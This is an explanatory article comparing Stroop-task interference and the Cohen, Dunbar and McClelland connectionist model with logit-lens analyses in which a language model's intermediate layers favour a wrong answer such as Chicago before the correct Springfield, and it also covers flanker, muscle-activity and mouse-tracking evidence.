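# Reaction-time interference in Stroop models and layer-by-layer answer changes in language models

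## The Stroop effect, the transformer and the question that joins them

The Stroop effect is the delay in naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. Someone asked to name the ink colour of GREEN printed in red will nearly always say "red", but will take longer than for a row of red Xs. J. Ridley Stroop described the effect in 1935, and hundreds of experiments have followed. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, explained it with a connectionist model, a simulated network of simple units that pass activation to one another. In their account, activation takes time to build up, and a conflicting word slows the build-up for the right response.

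Language models show no Stroop-like delay within a single step of computation, but researchers have found a pattern in them that looks similar. When they decode a model's internal state after each layer, the decoded answer to some questions is a familiar wrong one in the middle layers and the right one only near the end. In both cases, a strong habit may come first and the correct answer may have to overcome it. Whether the similarity goes that deep depends on what reaction times and decoded answers each measure.

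### The task and its times

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) timed students with a stopwatch as they worked through sheets of a hundred items. They took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of a hundred squares. Naming the ink colours of a hundred colour words, each printed in a colour other than the one it named, took 110.3 seconds, or 74 per cent longer. When students instead read such words aloud and ignored the ink, they took only 2.3 seconds longer per hundred than with words printed in black, a difference too small to be reliable.

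Stroop measured interference by the added time. Comparing it with language models requires a slightly broader definition, in which interference is the increase in time, or the drop in accuracy or in the correct answer's probability margin, that a competing answer causes.

Later experimenters timed single responses in milliseconds, and Cohen and colleagues collect the typical values. Reading a colour word takes about 350–450 ms, and naming the colour of a patch or a row of Xs takes about 550–650 ms. A conflicting word adds roughly 100 ms to the naming time (interference), while a congruent one, such as RED in red ink, takes off about 20 to 50 ms (facilitation). The ink colour has almost no effect on reading. Stroop's own figures give nearly half a second of interference per item. Part of the difference from the later figure probably comes from his instruction to correct every mistake, which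 added the time spent on mistakes to the total.

In colour naming, the word supplies what psychologists call the prepotent answer, the one that training or habit favours before the instruction is taken into account. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the speed of reading relative to colour naming cannot fully explain the interference. If it could, a colour shown early enough should interfere with reading. They cite an experiment by Glaser and Glaser (1982) that varied the stimulus-onset asynchrony, the delay between the appearance of the colour and that of the word. The colour did not interfere with reading even when it appeared 400 ms before the word. Cohen and colleagues instead look to the strength that practice gives each pathway.

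### What a reaction time can reveal

Psychologists cannot directly observe how a person chooses between "red" and "green", so they study the choice through response times, a method called mental chronometry. Carr, Arrington and Fitzpatrick (2023), in *Integrating cognition in the laboratory with cognition in the real world*, describe it as the use of speed and accuracy, under conditions the experimenter varies, to infer how mental processes are organised. The inference requires participants to give the fastest correct response they can, and the recorded time must cover the whole of the intended task and nothing else. Daydreaming or double-checking an answer adds time unrelated to colour naming. In the Stroop task, response time is more informative than accuracy because people make few errors.

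One of the oldest methods of this kind is subtraction, which the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders introduced in the nineteenth century. As *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* explains, it compares the mean times of two tasks that supposedly differ by a single process and takes the difference as the duration of that process. Stroop interference is also a difference between two mean times, but it is harder to interpret because a conflict trial may involve the same steps running more slowly rather than an extra step.

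Evidence-accumulation models allow for this. In the best known of them, the diffusion model, noisy evidence for one response over another adds up until it reaches a threshold, the amount needed to trigger a response. The reaction time is the time taken to reach the threshold plus some time for seeing and speaking. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* describes how psychologists now use the model in a wide range of tasks to estimate hidden quantities from response times and error rates. In such a model, a conflicting word can delay the response just by slowing the build-up of evidence for "red".

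The word's influence need not put "green" in the lead at any point. Cohen and colleagues stress that this influence is only partial in their simulation, too weak to determine the response but strong enough to delay it. The usual 100 ms delay alone therefore can't show whether the wrong response briefly led or the right response was ahead throughout but built up more slowly.

### From prompt to next token

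A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One run of an input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

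Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose components *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lays out in detail. A forward pass begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, which in models of this type means earlier ones, and a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as an equation which, with $a_\ell$ for the attention output of layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for the feed-forward output, reads

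$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell .$$

The running total $h_\ell$ is the state of the residual stream after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the product is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

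$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\big).$$

If the text is "The capital of Illinois is", a model that has learned the fact will give "Springfield" a high probability at this point. It will have gone through the same number of layers as it would for an easier or harder question, because an ordinary forward pass doesn't stop early when the answer is already clear.

### The logit lens

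Training fits the unembedding matrix to the final state $h_L$. But every earlier state has the same length as $h_L$, so an observer is free to apply the same operation to any of them. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist did so with GPT-2 in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and called the method the logit lens:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's output. At an earlier layer $\ell$, it gives the distribution that would result if the output step came directly after that layer. The final state is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, and the derivation in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) shows that the lens drops all of those additions.

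Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why a vector from a middle layer can decode into something sensible. Each layer adds to its input, which makes leaving the input alone easy to learn, and the usual training methods favour many small changes over a few big ones. Directions in the vector space therefore tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the residual stream as tracing a path through the space of token vectors, where each point on the path maps to a distribution over tokens. Sensible decoding isn't guaranteed, because, as nostalgebraist points out, one can imagine a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. Its outputs would be identical to GPT-2's, but the lens would return nonsense.

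The intermediate distributions are also part of the observer's calculation, not the network's. Layer 21 receives the vector $h_{20}$ rather than a ranked list of cities.

### Chicago, then Springfield

The Illinois prompt comes from a set of questions about capitals that Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, put together for comparing models with people. Springfield is the capital. Chicago is the state's largest city, and for many people the first one that comes to mind, which makes it the prepotent answer. To follow the two through the network, Hu and colleagues take the log-odds of the correct over the competing answer at each layer:

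$$D_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{Springfield}) - \log p_\ell(\text{Chicago}).$$

If a name has several tokens, only the first is used. The sequence of these values is the layer trajectory. A value is negative when Chicago is ahead of Springfield and positive when Springfield is ahead.

Suppose, for example, that at layer 20 of a 40-layer model the lens gives Chicago a logit of 5 and Springfield a logit of 3. The softmax divides by the same total for every token, so the total cancels when two tokens are compared. $D_{20}$ is therefore $3 - 5 = -2$, and Chicago is about seven times as probable as Springfield. At layer 40 Chicago still has a logit of 5, but Springfield's has risen to 8. $D_{40}$ is then 3, and Springfield is about twenty times as probable as Chicago, so the trajectory crosses zero somewhere between the two layers. The comparison covers only these two tokens, and a third may well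 be more probable than both at layer 20.

Does a late change in the decoded answer relate to the forward pass as slowed responding relates to human processing time? Human processing time increases when the task gets harder, but the forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so "late" can only mean at a later layer. Psychologists measure a delay, while the lens shows one answer overtaking another, which can happen without a delay. For the analogy to hold, depth in the network would have to play some of the role that time plays in a person, and the competing answer would have to be the reason the change comes late.

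The answer matters to anyone who wants to use language models to study the mind. Hu and colleagues present trajectories of this shape as signs of competitor interference inside a single forward pass. They draw inspiration from dual-process theories, in which a quick intuitive answer can conflict with a slower considered one, and suggest that a language model might serve as an explicit model of human processing, not merely as a mapping from questions to answers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like* (Kuribayashi et al., 2025) also links layers to time, relating earlier layers to fast measures of human reading and later layers to slower ones. If a late crossing reflects real competition, researchers can observe two processes with different answers competing in one network. Otherwise, the trajectory may show only the order in which information becomes readable.

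### What "the model first thought Chicago" could mean

People who look at such a trajectory tend to say that the model first thought Chicago and then changed its mind. Technical writing is not much more careful. Nostalgebraist writes of what GPT "believes" after each step, *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* uses "knows", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the decoded distribution the model's "tentative" one. This language mixes at least three claims that need different evidence.

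The weakest claim is that Chicago is decodable at layer 20, meaning that the output step, applied to $h_{20}$, ranks Chicago above Springfield. The lens establishes this directly, because it depends only on $h_{20}$ and the output matrix. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the same idea to measure the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct token first at a given layer. It treats this share as showing how "linearly accessible" the answer is at that layer, which here means accessible by applying the output matrix. Nostalgebraist warned from the start that the activations probably contain other information that the lens misses.

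To say that the network uses the Chicago signal is a further claim, because it means that later layers would compute something different without it. A vector that represents Illinois may score well against the output row for Chicago just because the two so often occur together in text, while the layers that find the capital use other directions. Or those layers might use the signal to reach Springfield, if "large city in Illinois" were a step on the way to the capital. The lens cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires changing the internal state and observing the effect on the output, for instance by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

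The analogy with the Stroop task also requires the two answers to compete over time, so that Springfield's rise is slower or smaller because Chicago is there. In the made-up example, Springfield's logit rose from 3 to 8 while Chicago's stayed the same, and Chicago's share of their combined probability fell from 88 per cent to 5. The softmax alone produces this fall, because shares of a fixed total cannot all rise together, though on a plot of probabilities it would look like one answer driving out the other. We cannot tell from the trajectory whether Springfield would have reached 8 sooner, or gone higher, if Chicago had stayed near zero.

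Chicago came first, but it might not have interfered with the later answer. In Glaser and Glaser's experiment, the colour appeared 400 ms before the word and made no difference to reading.

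## How the 1990 Stroop simulation turns conflict into slower responses

Every activation in a simulation can be inspected, unlike in a person, and the 1990 model by Cohen and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. When the word and the colour appear together, the correct response leads on average throughout, but the conflicting word still delays it.

### Two pathways that meet at the response

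The network has one pathway for colours and one for words. Each begins with two input units, for red and green, which feed two intermediate units. Both pathways end at the same two output units, which stand for saying "red" and saying "green". Activation runs only forward, from input to intermediate to output, though later models add backward and sideways connections. Each connection has a weight. The red input excites the intermediate unit for red and inhibits the one for green, and the intermediate units act on the outputs in the same way.

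The right answer to GREEN in red ink is "red" in colour naming and "green" in word reading, so the model needs an input that specifies the task. Two task-demand units provide it. One connects to both intermediate units in the colour pathway, and the other to both in the word pathway. Every intermediate unit has a constant bias of −4, which keeps its activation near zero. An active task-demand unit adds 4 to the input of each intermediate unit in its own pathway, cancelling the bias. Because it adds the same amount to both, it carries no information about which colour is present.

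Cancelling a bias works as attention because of the logistic function, which converts a unit's net input $x$ into an activation between 0 and 1:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} .$$

The curve is S-shaped, with a slope of 0.25 at its steepest point, $x = 0$, and about 0.018 at $x = -4$. A small input therefore moves an attended unit about fourteen times as much as an unattended one. During colour naming, the word pathway still works but is much less sensitive.

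Cohen and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error at the output. The four training patterns paired each of two colours with the colour task and each of two words with the word task. They left out conflicting and congruent stimuli because they assumed people seldom meet them in ordinary life. Each round included both words but had only a one-in-ten chance of including each colour, so words received ten times as much practice. Training stopped once the network answered every test stimulus correctly within 50 processing cycles.

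The practice made the word pathway stronger than the colour pathway. The weights from input to intermediate units reached 2.63 for words and 2.20 for colours. Both sets started at 2, which gave the network a usable code for each stimulus. The weights from the intermediate units to the outputs started near zero, and most of the learning took place there. A tutorial for PsyNeuLink, a software package for building cognitive models, recreates the trained network with rounded weights, using output weights of 2.5 for words and 1.3 for colours.

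The modellers got comparable results with ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 after adjusting other parameters, so the ratio need not be exactly 10:1. They chose the biases and task-demand weights themselves, and training did not change them. The simulation therefore explains how reading becomes the stronger habit, but the ability to follow an instruction is built in.

### How activation builds up

The model takes its time course from an older model, the system of processes "in cascade" that McClelland described in *On the Time-Relations of Mental Processes* (1979). In cascade processing, every level of a network continuously passes on partial activation before it has finished. The alternative was a chain of discrete stages, each of which finishes before passing on a result.

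Psychologists had a standard method for finding such stages. If two experimental changes each slow a response, and their effects add up when combined, the changes presumably act on different stages. McClelland showed that in the cascade model, too, changes to the rates of two different processes should have additive effects on reaction time, while changes to the rate of the same process tend to interact. Additive effects therefore can't establish that one process finishes before the next begins.

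The 1979 model used linear units and could not learn. Cohen and colleagues kept its treatment of time and added the logistic function and backpropagation. On each cycle $t$, unit $j$ receives the weighted sum of the activations one level below,

$$\mathrm{net}_j(t) = \sum_i a_i(t)\, w_{ij},$$

and mixes it into a running average of what it has received so far:

$$\overline{\mathrm{net}}_j(t) = \tau\, \mathrm{net}_j(t) + (1-\tau)\,\overline{\mathrm{net}}_j(t-1).$$

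The unit's activation is the logistic function of this average. The rate $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the average follows its input. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the input jumps to a new value and stays there, the average covers 10 per cent of the distance to that value after one cycle, 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. This gradual approach to a stable state under constant input is called settling.

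If $\tau$ is 1, the old average drops out of the equation. Each level then responds fully in one step, and the effect of a stimulus passes through the network in a single sweep. The final activations are the same as before, because they depend only on the input and the weights. Changing $\tau$ affects only how long the network takes to reach them.

Time and depth are therefore separate in this model. The network has three levels, whatever the stimulus or the value of $\tau$. Time is measured in cycles, and every level above the input updates on each cycle. Interference, in the sense of added time, is visible in a plot of the "red" output over forty cycles, which follows one unit at one level, but not in a plot of activation from input to output on a single cycle.

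### From activation to a reaction time

Output activation alone doesn't produce a response. For that, the model has an accumulator for each possible answer, a total that starts every trial at zero. On each cycle the program adds a random amount to the total for response $i$. The amount comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the mean

$$\mu_i = 0.1\,\big(a_i - \max_{j \neq i} a_j\big).$$

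The evidence for a response depends on how much more active its output unit is than the most active competing unit. With two responses, the mean evidence added to one total is always the negative of the mean added to the other. The model responds as soon as either total reaches the threshold of 1.0. Additional random noise enters the net input of every intermediate and output unit, so the same stimulus produces different response times on different trials.

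A trial begins with the task-demand unit alone. The network settles into a ready state in which both outputs rest at 0.5. Then the stimulus appears, and the number of cycles up to the response is the simulated reaction time. Cohen and colleagues averaged 100 trials for each condition and converted cycles to milliseconds with the straight line that best fitted the human data. For the basic Stroop task this was

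$$\text{reaction time in ms} = 12 \times \text{cycles} + 206 .$$

The constant covers processes that the model leaves out, such as early vision and speaking.

### GREEN in red ink, worked through

Suppose the task is to name the ink colour of the word GREEN printed in red. The task-demand unit supports the colour pathway and cancels its bias. The red input sends 2.20 to the intermediate unit for red and −2.20 to the one for green. The logistic function turns these into activations of 0.90 and 0.10, a difference of 0.80 in favour of red.

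The word pathway receives no attention, so its bias of −4 remains. The unit for GREEN receives 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and settles at 0.20. The unit for RED receives −2.63 − 4 = −6.63 and settles at about 0.001. The difference of 0.20 favours green and is a quarter of the colour's effect at the intermediate level.

The word's larger output weight partly makes up for its earlier loss of strength. The colour adds 1.3 × 0.80 = 1.04 to the net input of "red", and the word subtracts 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.50. This leaves "red" with a net input of 0.54 and "green" with −0.54, so they settle at activations of 0.63 and 0.37. Without a word, "red" would have had a net input of 1.04 and settled at 0.74.

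The same arithmetic applies to all six conditions of the experiment. The last column divides the threshold by the mean step. It leaves out noise and the cycles the units need to build up their activation.

| Task | Stimulus | Right response | Wrong response | Mean step | Cycles to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour naming | red, no word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.048 | 21 |
| Colour naming | GREEN in red | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.026 | 38 |
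| Colour naming | RED in red | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.065 | 15 |
| Word reading | RED, no colour | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.079 | 13 |
| Word reading | RED in green | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.076 | 13 |
| Word reading | RED in red | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 12 |

These results show the whole human pattern, including the smaller effect of a congruent word. The full simulation also reproduced it, as did *stroop cohen etal 1990* (2019), a university course's code repository that rebuilds the model in PsyNeuLink.

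The activations in the table do not depend on $\tau$. With $\tau = 1$ the units would reach them almost at once, and the accumulators would still need about 17 more cycles for the conflicting stimulus than for the plain colour. So the model can produce interference without gradual build-up in the units, but it needs a decision stage that keeps sampling the output until it has enough evidence, because this stage turns a smaller margin between the responses into a longer wait.

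The decision stage also does much to make interference larger than facilitation. The word raises or lowers net input by the same amount, 0.50. Cohen and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to the flattening of the logistic curve near its ceiling, where a given increase in input raises activation less than an equal decrease lowers it. In the worked example this makes only a modest difference, with activation rising by 0.08 or falling by 0.11. The fixed threshold then widens the gap, because slowing an accumulator by a given amount adds more cycles than speeding it up by the same amount saves. Neither the curve nor the threshold was included to produce the asymmetry, which earlier theorists had often attributed to two separate mechanisms.

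The amount of attention also affects response speed. When the modellers reduced the activation of the task-demand unit, both tasks became slower, even word reading, which psychologists had often treated as independent of attention. Colour naming needed more of this activation than word reading to reach the same speed, and still more when a conflicting word was present.

Competition at the output also explains a finding from a picture-naming version of the task. In a 1985 experiment by Dunbar, people named pictures of five animals, each with a word printed over it. They took an average of 781 ms when the word named one of the other four animals, 748 ms when it named an animal that was never an answer, and 657 ms when there was no conflicting word. Cohen and colleagues gave the output units for the words that were never answers a small bias of −0.1, chosen to best fit the data, and their model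 produced times of 777, 750 and 664 ms.

That simulation converted cycles to milliseconds with the formula 4.5 × cycles + 488, so a cycle lasted 4.5 ms, compared with 12 ms in the basic task. A model cycle therefore has no fixed duration. The simulations predict which conditions are slower and how the differences compare in size, but the absolute times come from the human data.

### Practice can reverse the interference

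If interference depends on the relative strength of two pathways, enough training on the weaker task should reverse it. MacLeod and Dunbar tested this in 1988 by teaching people to call each of four arbitrary shapes by a colour name and having them practise for 20 days. On the first, fifth and last days, the shapes also appeared in coloured inks that matched or conflicted with their new names, and people named either the shape or the ink.

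After 72 trials per shape, naming the shapes was still more than 100 ms slower than naming colours. A conflicting ink colour slowed shape naming, but the shapes did not affect colour naming. After 504 trials, each task interfered with the other. After 2,520 trials, shape naming was slightly faster than colour naming, the shapes strongly slowed colour naming, and the ink colour only slightly affected shape naming.

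On the first day, colour naming thus played the role that word reading plays in the Stroop task. This is hard to reconcile with the older theory that a process is either automatic, and therefore able to interfere, or controlled, and therefore open to interference. Under that theory, colour naming would have to be controlled when it competes with words and automatic when it competes with new shapes.

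Cohen and colleagues took the network trained on words and colours and added an untrained pathway for shapes. The network saw each stimulus the same number of times as the human participants had, and it kept learning during the tests, as they presumably did. As in people, colours interfered with shape naming at first, and shapes interfered with colour naming after training. The colour pathway started with the same weights as in the basic Stroop simulation, where words interfered with colour naming, so its effect on shape naming depended on its strength relative to the competing pathway.

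Practice also speeds up a task, with gains that are large at first and then shrink, a pattern that a power law describes well. In a separate simulation of 100,000 rounds of colour training, the model's mean reaction time fell towards its limit as a power of the amount of practice, with an exponent of −0.67, and the standard deviation fell with an exponent of −0.74. The power law held from the start only because the input weights were already in place. When the network had to learn both sets of weights, it first went through a long slow phase.

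The modellers had to adjust the simulation to fit the shape experiment. The new pathway was at first far slower than people, so they added a second, indirect route for shape naming, with hand-set weights, to represent a beginner's deliberate strategies. They also chose the learning rate that best matched the interference at the three test points. The exact course of the reversal is therefore weaker evidence for the account, but the reversal itself is still good evidence because it follows from training one pathway while the other keeps or loses its lead.

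At 504 trials, colours and shapes interfered with each other substantially in people but only a little in the simulation, and no choice of parameters seemed to fix this. Cohen and colleagues argue against explaining the human result as an average over trials on which the colour was stronger and trials on which the shape was. Such an average should be smaller than the one-way interference early or late in training, but the observed interference was about as large. They left this as an open problem for any model of interference.

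### Which response is ahead, and when

The table describes only the settled network. When the word and colour appear together, "red" also leads "green" earlier in the model's processing, even though reading is the faster process and could in principle have put the wrong response ahead at first.

At onset, the colour units are on the steepest part of the logistic curve and the word units are on a nearly flat part. The difference between the two units of a pathway grows at a rate proportional to its input weight times the slope of the curve. This product is 2.20 × 0.25 = 0.55 for colours and 2.63 × 0.018 = 0.046 for words (using the unrounded slope). The colour's advantage is therefore about twelve to one at the intermediate level and about six to one after the output weights. As the word units move onto a steeper part of the curve, the ratio at the output falls, reaching about two to one in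 the settled state.

So the colour's input to "red" exceeds the word's opposing input on every cycle, which makes the net input to "red" always positive. The running average of that input is also positive, so from a starting value of 0.5, the mean activation of "red", the correct response, stays above 0.5 and that of "green" stays below it. The conflicting word's relative influence is smallest at the start and largest at the end.

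The word's intermediate units settle 0.20 apart and the colour's settle 0.80 apart, so the word could take the lead only if its output weight were about four times the colour's. In the PsyNeuLink tutorial it is not quite twice as large, so small rounding errors in the weights would not change the conclusion. The word does not lead at an earlier layer either. At the intermediate level, the word's unit for green reaches 0.20 while the colour's unit for red reaches 0.90, and the two pathways do not meet any earlier.

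Runs without noise show most clearly how the delay arises. With $\tau$ at 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the total for "red" reaches the threshold after about 35 cycles when there is no word and after about 48 when the word is GREEN. The two runs are nearly identical for the first few cycles. After ten cycles, the margin between "red" and "green" is 0.19 without the word and 0.15 with it, and after twenty it is 0.35 without the word and 0.24 with it. The whole delay of 13 cycles, or roughly 150 ms at 12 ms a cycle, comes from "red" gaining its lead more slowly.

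On a single trial, however, noise can put either total ahead early on, because the mean steps are then small compared with their standard deviation of 0.1. Even from settled activations, and with independent noise in the two accumulators, the total for "green" would be ahead of the total for "red" after ten cycles on about 12 per cent of conflict trials, against less than 2 per cent without the word. Conflict therefore makes an early lead for the wrong answer more common, but the lead disappears in the average over trials.

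The delay also occurs without noise. Cohen and colleagues described an earlier version of the model in a 1988 technical report, with colours trained three fifths as often as words and no randomness in the test trials. It had no accumulators and responded when one output's share of the total output activation reached 0.6. A conflicting word still delayed the response by 12 cycles, and a congruent word sped it up by 5.

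### Giving the word or the colour a head start

Showing one part of the stimulus before the other is a more systematic way to change which response is ahead. Glaser and Glaser varied the stimulus-onset asynchrony (SOA) from 400 ms with the colour first to 400 ms with the word first, and found that showing the colour early did not affect reading.

In the model, too, presenting the colour early does little to increase its influence, because that influence soon reaches a ceiling. To simulate the experiment, Cohen and colleagues lowered the bias in the unattended pathway from −4 to −4.9, since interference is smaller when the word and the colour are in separate places. With this bias, an unattended colour can shift the output by at most 0.08, compared with 2.16 for the attended word. When the task is to name the colour, the unattended word can shift the output by up to 0.23, compared with 1.04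 for the colour. Relative to the attended signal, an unattended word has about six times the influence of an unattended colour, however early either appears.

In the simulation, colours therefore interfered little with reading at any SOA. There was slight interference when the colour appeared well before the word, whereas Glaser and Glaser found none. The modellers cite data from Neumann in which early colours slowed reading slightly under some conditions, so this discrepancy may not count against the model.

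When the word appears before the colour, the model does favour the wrong response at first. Suppose GREEN has been on the screen long enough for the network to settle, and the task is to name a colour that has yet to appear. Nothing opposes the word's weak push of 0.23, so the outputs settle at 0.56 for "green" and 0.44 for "red". When the red patch appears, the colour pathway needs time to reverse this. With $\tau$ again at 0.1, "red" overtakes "green" on the seventh cycle. The leading response therefore changes from the habitual answer to the correct one over time, at a single level of the network.

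The crossing adds to the delay, and adds more if the accumulators are already running while the word is alone on the screen. The 1990 article does not specify whether they are. The 1988 version may have contained such cases too. In that version, Cohen and colleagues note that 0.6 was the lowest threshold at which every simulated condition led to the correct response, which suggests that in some condition a wrong response briefly held more than half of the output activation.

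In Glaser and Glaser's experiment, a word that appeared more than 200 ms before the colour interfered very little with people's colour naming, but the simulation produced more interference at these long intervals. The model therefore fails to match the human data at exactly the intervals that give the wrong response the most time to build up a lead.

Glaser and Glaser first attributed the human result to strategy. By 1988 they had instead suggested habituation, a fading of the response to an unchanging stimulus, and Cohen and colleagues adopt this explanation in their reply. Their model has no such process, so an early word keeps its full effect while it is on the screen. They add that habituation to colours would remove the small effect of early colours on reading, so one process could explain both misfits. However, the suggestion reached them as a personal communication, and they did not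 add habituation to the model to test whether the same rate of fading would fit both sets of data.

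## Human signs of an early wrong response and the settling models that explain them

In the 1990 model, a conflicting word shown at the same time as the colour slows the right response, but on average the wrong response is never ahead. In people the wrong response may be ahead at first, and mean reaction times can't show whether it is. Psychologists have therefore looked for measurements that show which response is ahead before the final one occurs.

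Much of this work uses the flanker task, which Eriksen and Eriksen introduced in 1974. The participant sees a row of letters and responds to the middle one, for example with one hand for H and the other for S. The surrounding letters, or flankers, match either the middle letter, as in HHHHH, or the letter assigned to the other hand, as in SSHSS. Conflicting flankers make people slower and less accurate, much as conflicting words do in the Stroop task. Because each hand gives a different answer, an experimenter can record signs of both answers at once.

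### Accuracy at different speeds

In *Pre- and Post-Stimulus Activation of Response Channels* (1988), Gratton, Coles and colleagues showed people the displays HHHHH, SSHSS, SSSSS and HHSHH and compared the accuracy of fast and slow responses. Very fast responses were at chance for every display, which suggests guessing. At intermediate speeds, accuracy was above chance when the flankers matched the middle letter and below chance when they conflicted with it. Slow responses were above chance for every display. A plot of accuracy against response time, called a conditional accuracy function, therefore has a dip when the flankers conflict with the middle letter.

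Guessing alone cannot produce the dip. Suppose that a proportion $g$ of the responses at some speed are guesses between two hands, and that the others are correct with probability $q$. The overall accuracy is then

$$A = 0.5\,g + (1-g)\,q .$$

$A$ can fall below 0.5 only if $q$ does, however large $g$ is. For example, if half of the responses are guesses and overall accuracy is 40 per cent, the other half must be correct only 30 per cent of the time. So at these speeds, the display biased people towards the wrong hand. Gratton and colleagues infer that people made these fast responses after a partial analysis of the display, and the slow, accurate ones after a complete analysis.

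Each response adds one point to this curve, at the time it occurred. The dip therefore shows that the wrong response was ahead on many of the trials that ended early. The slow, correct responses come from other trials, and their accuracy doesn't show which response was ahead 100 ms earlier. Researchers need a signal recorded during the trial to determine that.

### Activity in the wrong hand

Muscle activity can reveal an early wrong response. Participants in this research responded by squeezing a handle, and a squeeze counted once it reached a quarter of the person's maximum force. Electrodes recorded muscle activity in both arms, so they detected when the wrong hand began to squeeze, even if it went no further. *A parallel distributed processing approach to automaticity* (Cohen, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1992) reports that the recordings showed the correct and the wrong response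 can both become active on the same trial.

The experimenters also measured the time from the first muscle activity in the correct arm to the completed squeeze. The more active the wrong arm was, the longer this took. Cohen and colleagues regard the relationship as clear evidence that the responses compete. It is a correlation across trials, so a lapse of attention might in principle have caused both the wrong arm's activity and the delay. But slow perception of the letters cannot fully explain the delay, because the measured interval begins only once the correct arm is active.

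Corrected errors provide more direct evidence, because on those trials the wrong response clearly led before the right one did. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) describes a 1999 flanker experiment by Gehring and Fencsik in which people very often corrected a wrong response. The muscle activity for the error typically overlapped with that for the correction, so the right response was under way before the wrong one had ended. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) note that people often correct an error immediately even when instructed to suppress the correction.

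A brain signal called the lateralised readiness potential can reveal preparation that never reaches the muscles. The motor cortex on each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, and preparing to move that hand makes the scalp over that cortex more negative than the matching point on the other side. Researchers take the difference between the two sides, reverse its sign for one hand, and average over trials with both hands to cancel any constant difference between the sides. According to Eimer (1998), groups in Groningen and Illinois introduced the measure independently in 1988, and the Illinois group, which included Gratton and Coles, named it. Eimer also warns that brain activity unrelated to movement can contribute to the signal, and recommends comparing it with recordings from other parts of the scalp.

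When the flankers conflict with the middle letter, the signal can turn towards the wrong hand first and then reverse, even though the person responds correctly. Gratton and colleagues concluded from the potentials recorded after the display appeared that partial analysis of the letters could activate a response. The potentials recorded before it appeared predicted when a fast guess would occur and whether it would be correct. A person may therefore already be leaning towards one hand before the letters appear.

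When muscle activity began, response activation had reached about the same level on fast and slow trials. This fits a fixed response threshold, with response times varying because of noise and the build-up of evidence. Donchin, Coles and Kramer (1988) conclude in *The Event-Related Brain Potential as an Index of Information Processing*, a report on their laboratory's work, that information passes between processes continuously, or at least in several steps. The recordings are therefore evidence against a single handover from a finished perception to a response, but they don't distinguish cascade processing from a series of smaller handovers.

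The lateralised potential is too faint to measure reliably on a single trial, so researchers average many trials. An early shift towards the wrong hand in the average could therefore come from a slight shift on every trial or from one five times as large on a fifth of them.

### Mouse paths and the averaging problem

Mouse tracking makes the same difficulty easier to see. The participant moves the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two answers in the upper corners, while a program records its position many times a second. If the question is whether a whale is a mammal or a fish, the average path to "mammal" may bend towards "fish". Researchers have compared data from one such animal-category task with the layers of language models.

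One explanation of the bend is that both answers are partly active and the hand follows a changing mixture of the two. The average path can't establish this. Place the starting point at 0 on a horizontal scale, the right answer at +1 and the wrong one at −1. Suppose that on 70 of 100 trials the cursor goes straight to the right answer and is at +0.5 halfway through the movement. On the other 30 it heads for the wrong answer, has reached −0.6 by the same moment and then turns back sharply. The average position is

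$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times (-0.6) = 0.17 .$$

The average path is then a gentle curve bent towards the wrong answer, and no single movement followed it. The 30 false starts are also not visible in the average, because at the halfway point the average cursor position is on the correct side of the screen.

To separate the two cases, researchers have to examine the individual paths. They can sort the paths by shape before averaging, or plot how far each one strays from a straight line and check whether the values form one cluster or two. They also need people to start moving early, because someone who decides before moving the mouse will produce a straight path, however long the decision took and whichever answer was ahead in the meantime.

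The caution applies to any averaged trajectory. If the layer trajectories of a hundred questions average to a smooth rise from the wrong answer to the right one, the model may still have switched abruptly on each question, but at different layers. An average that favours the right answer at every layer may also include many questions on which the wrong answer led at some layers.

### What mutual inhibition adds

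The 1990 model keeps the right response ahead on average, so its early responses to conflicting stimuli should be correct more often than not. Noise can bring their accuracy down towards 50 per cent, but not below it. To explain the dip below 50 per cent, modellers added inhibition in both directions between units at the same level, so that a response that gains activation also suppresses its competitor.

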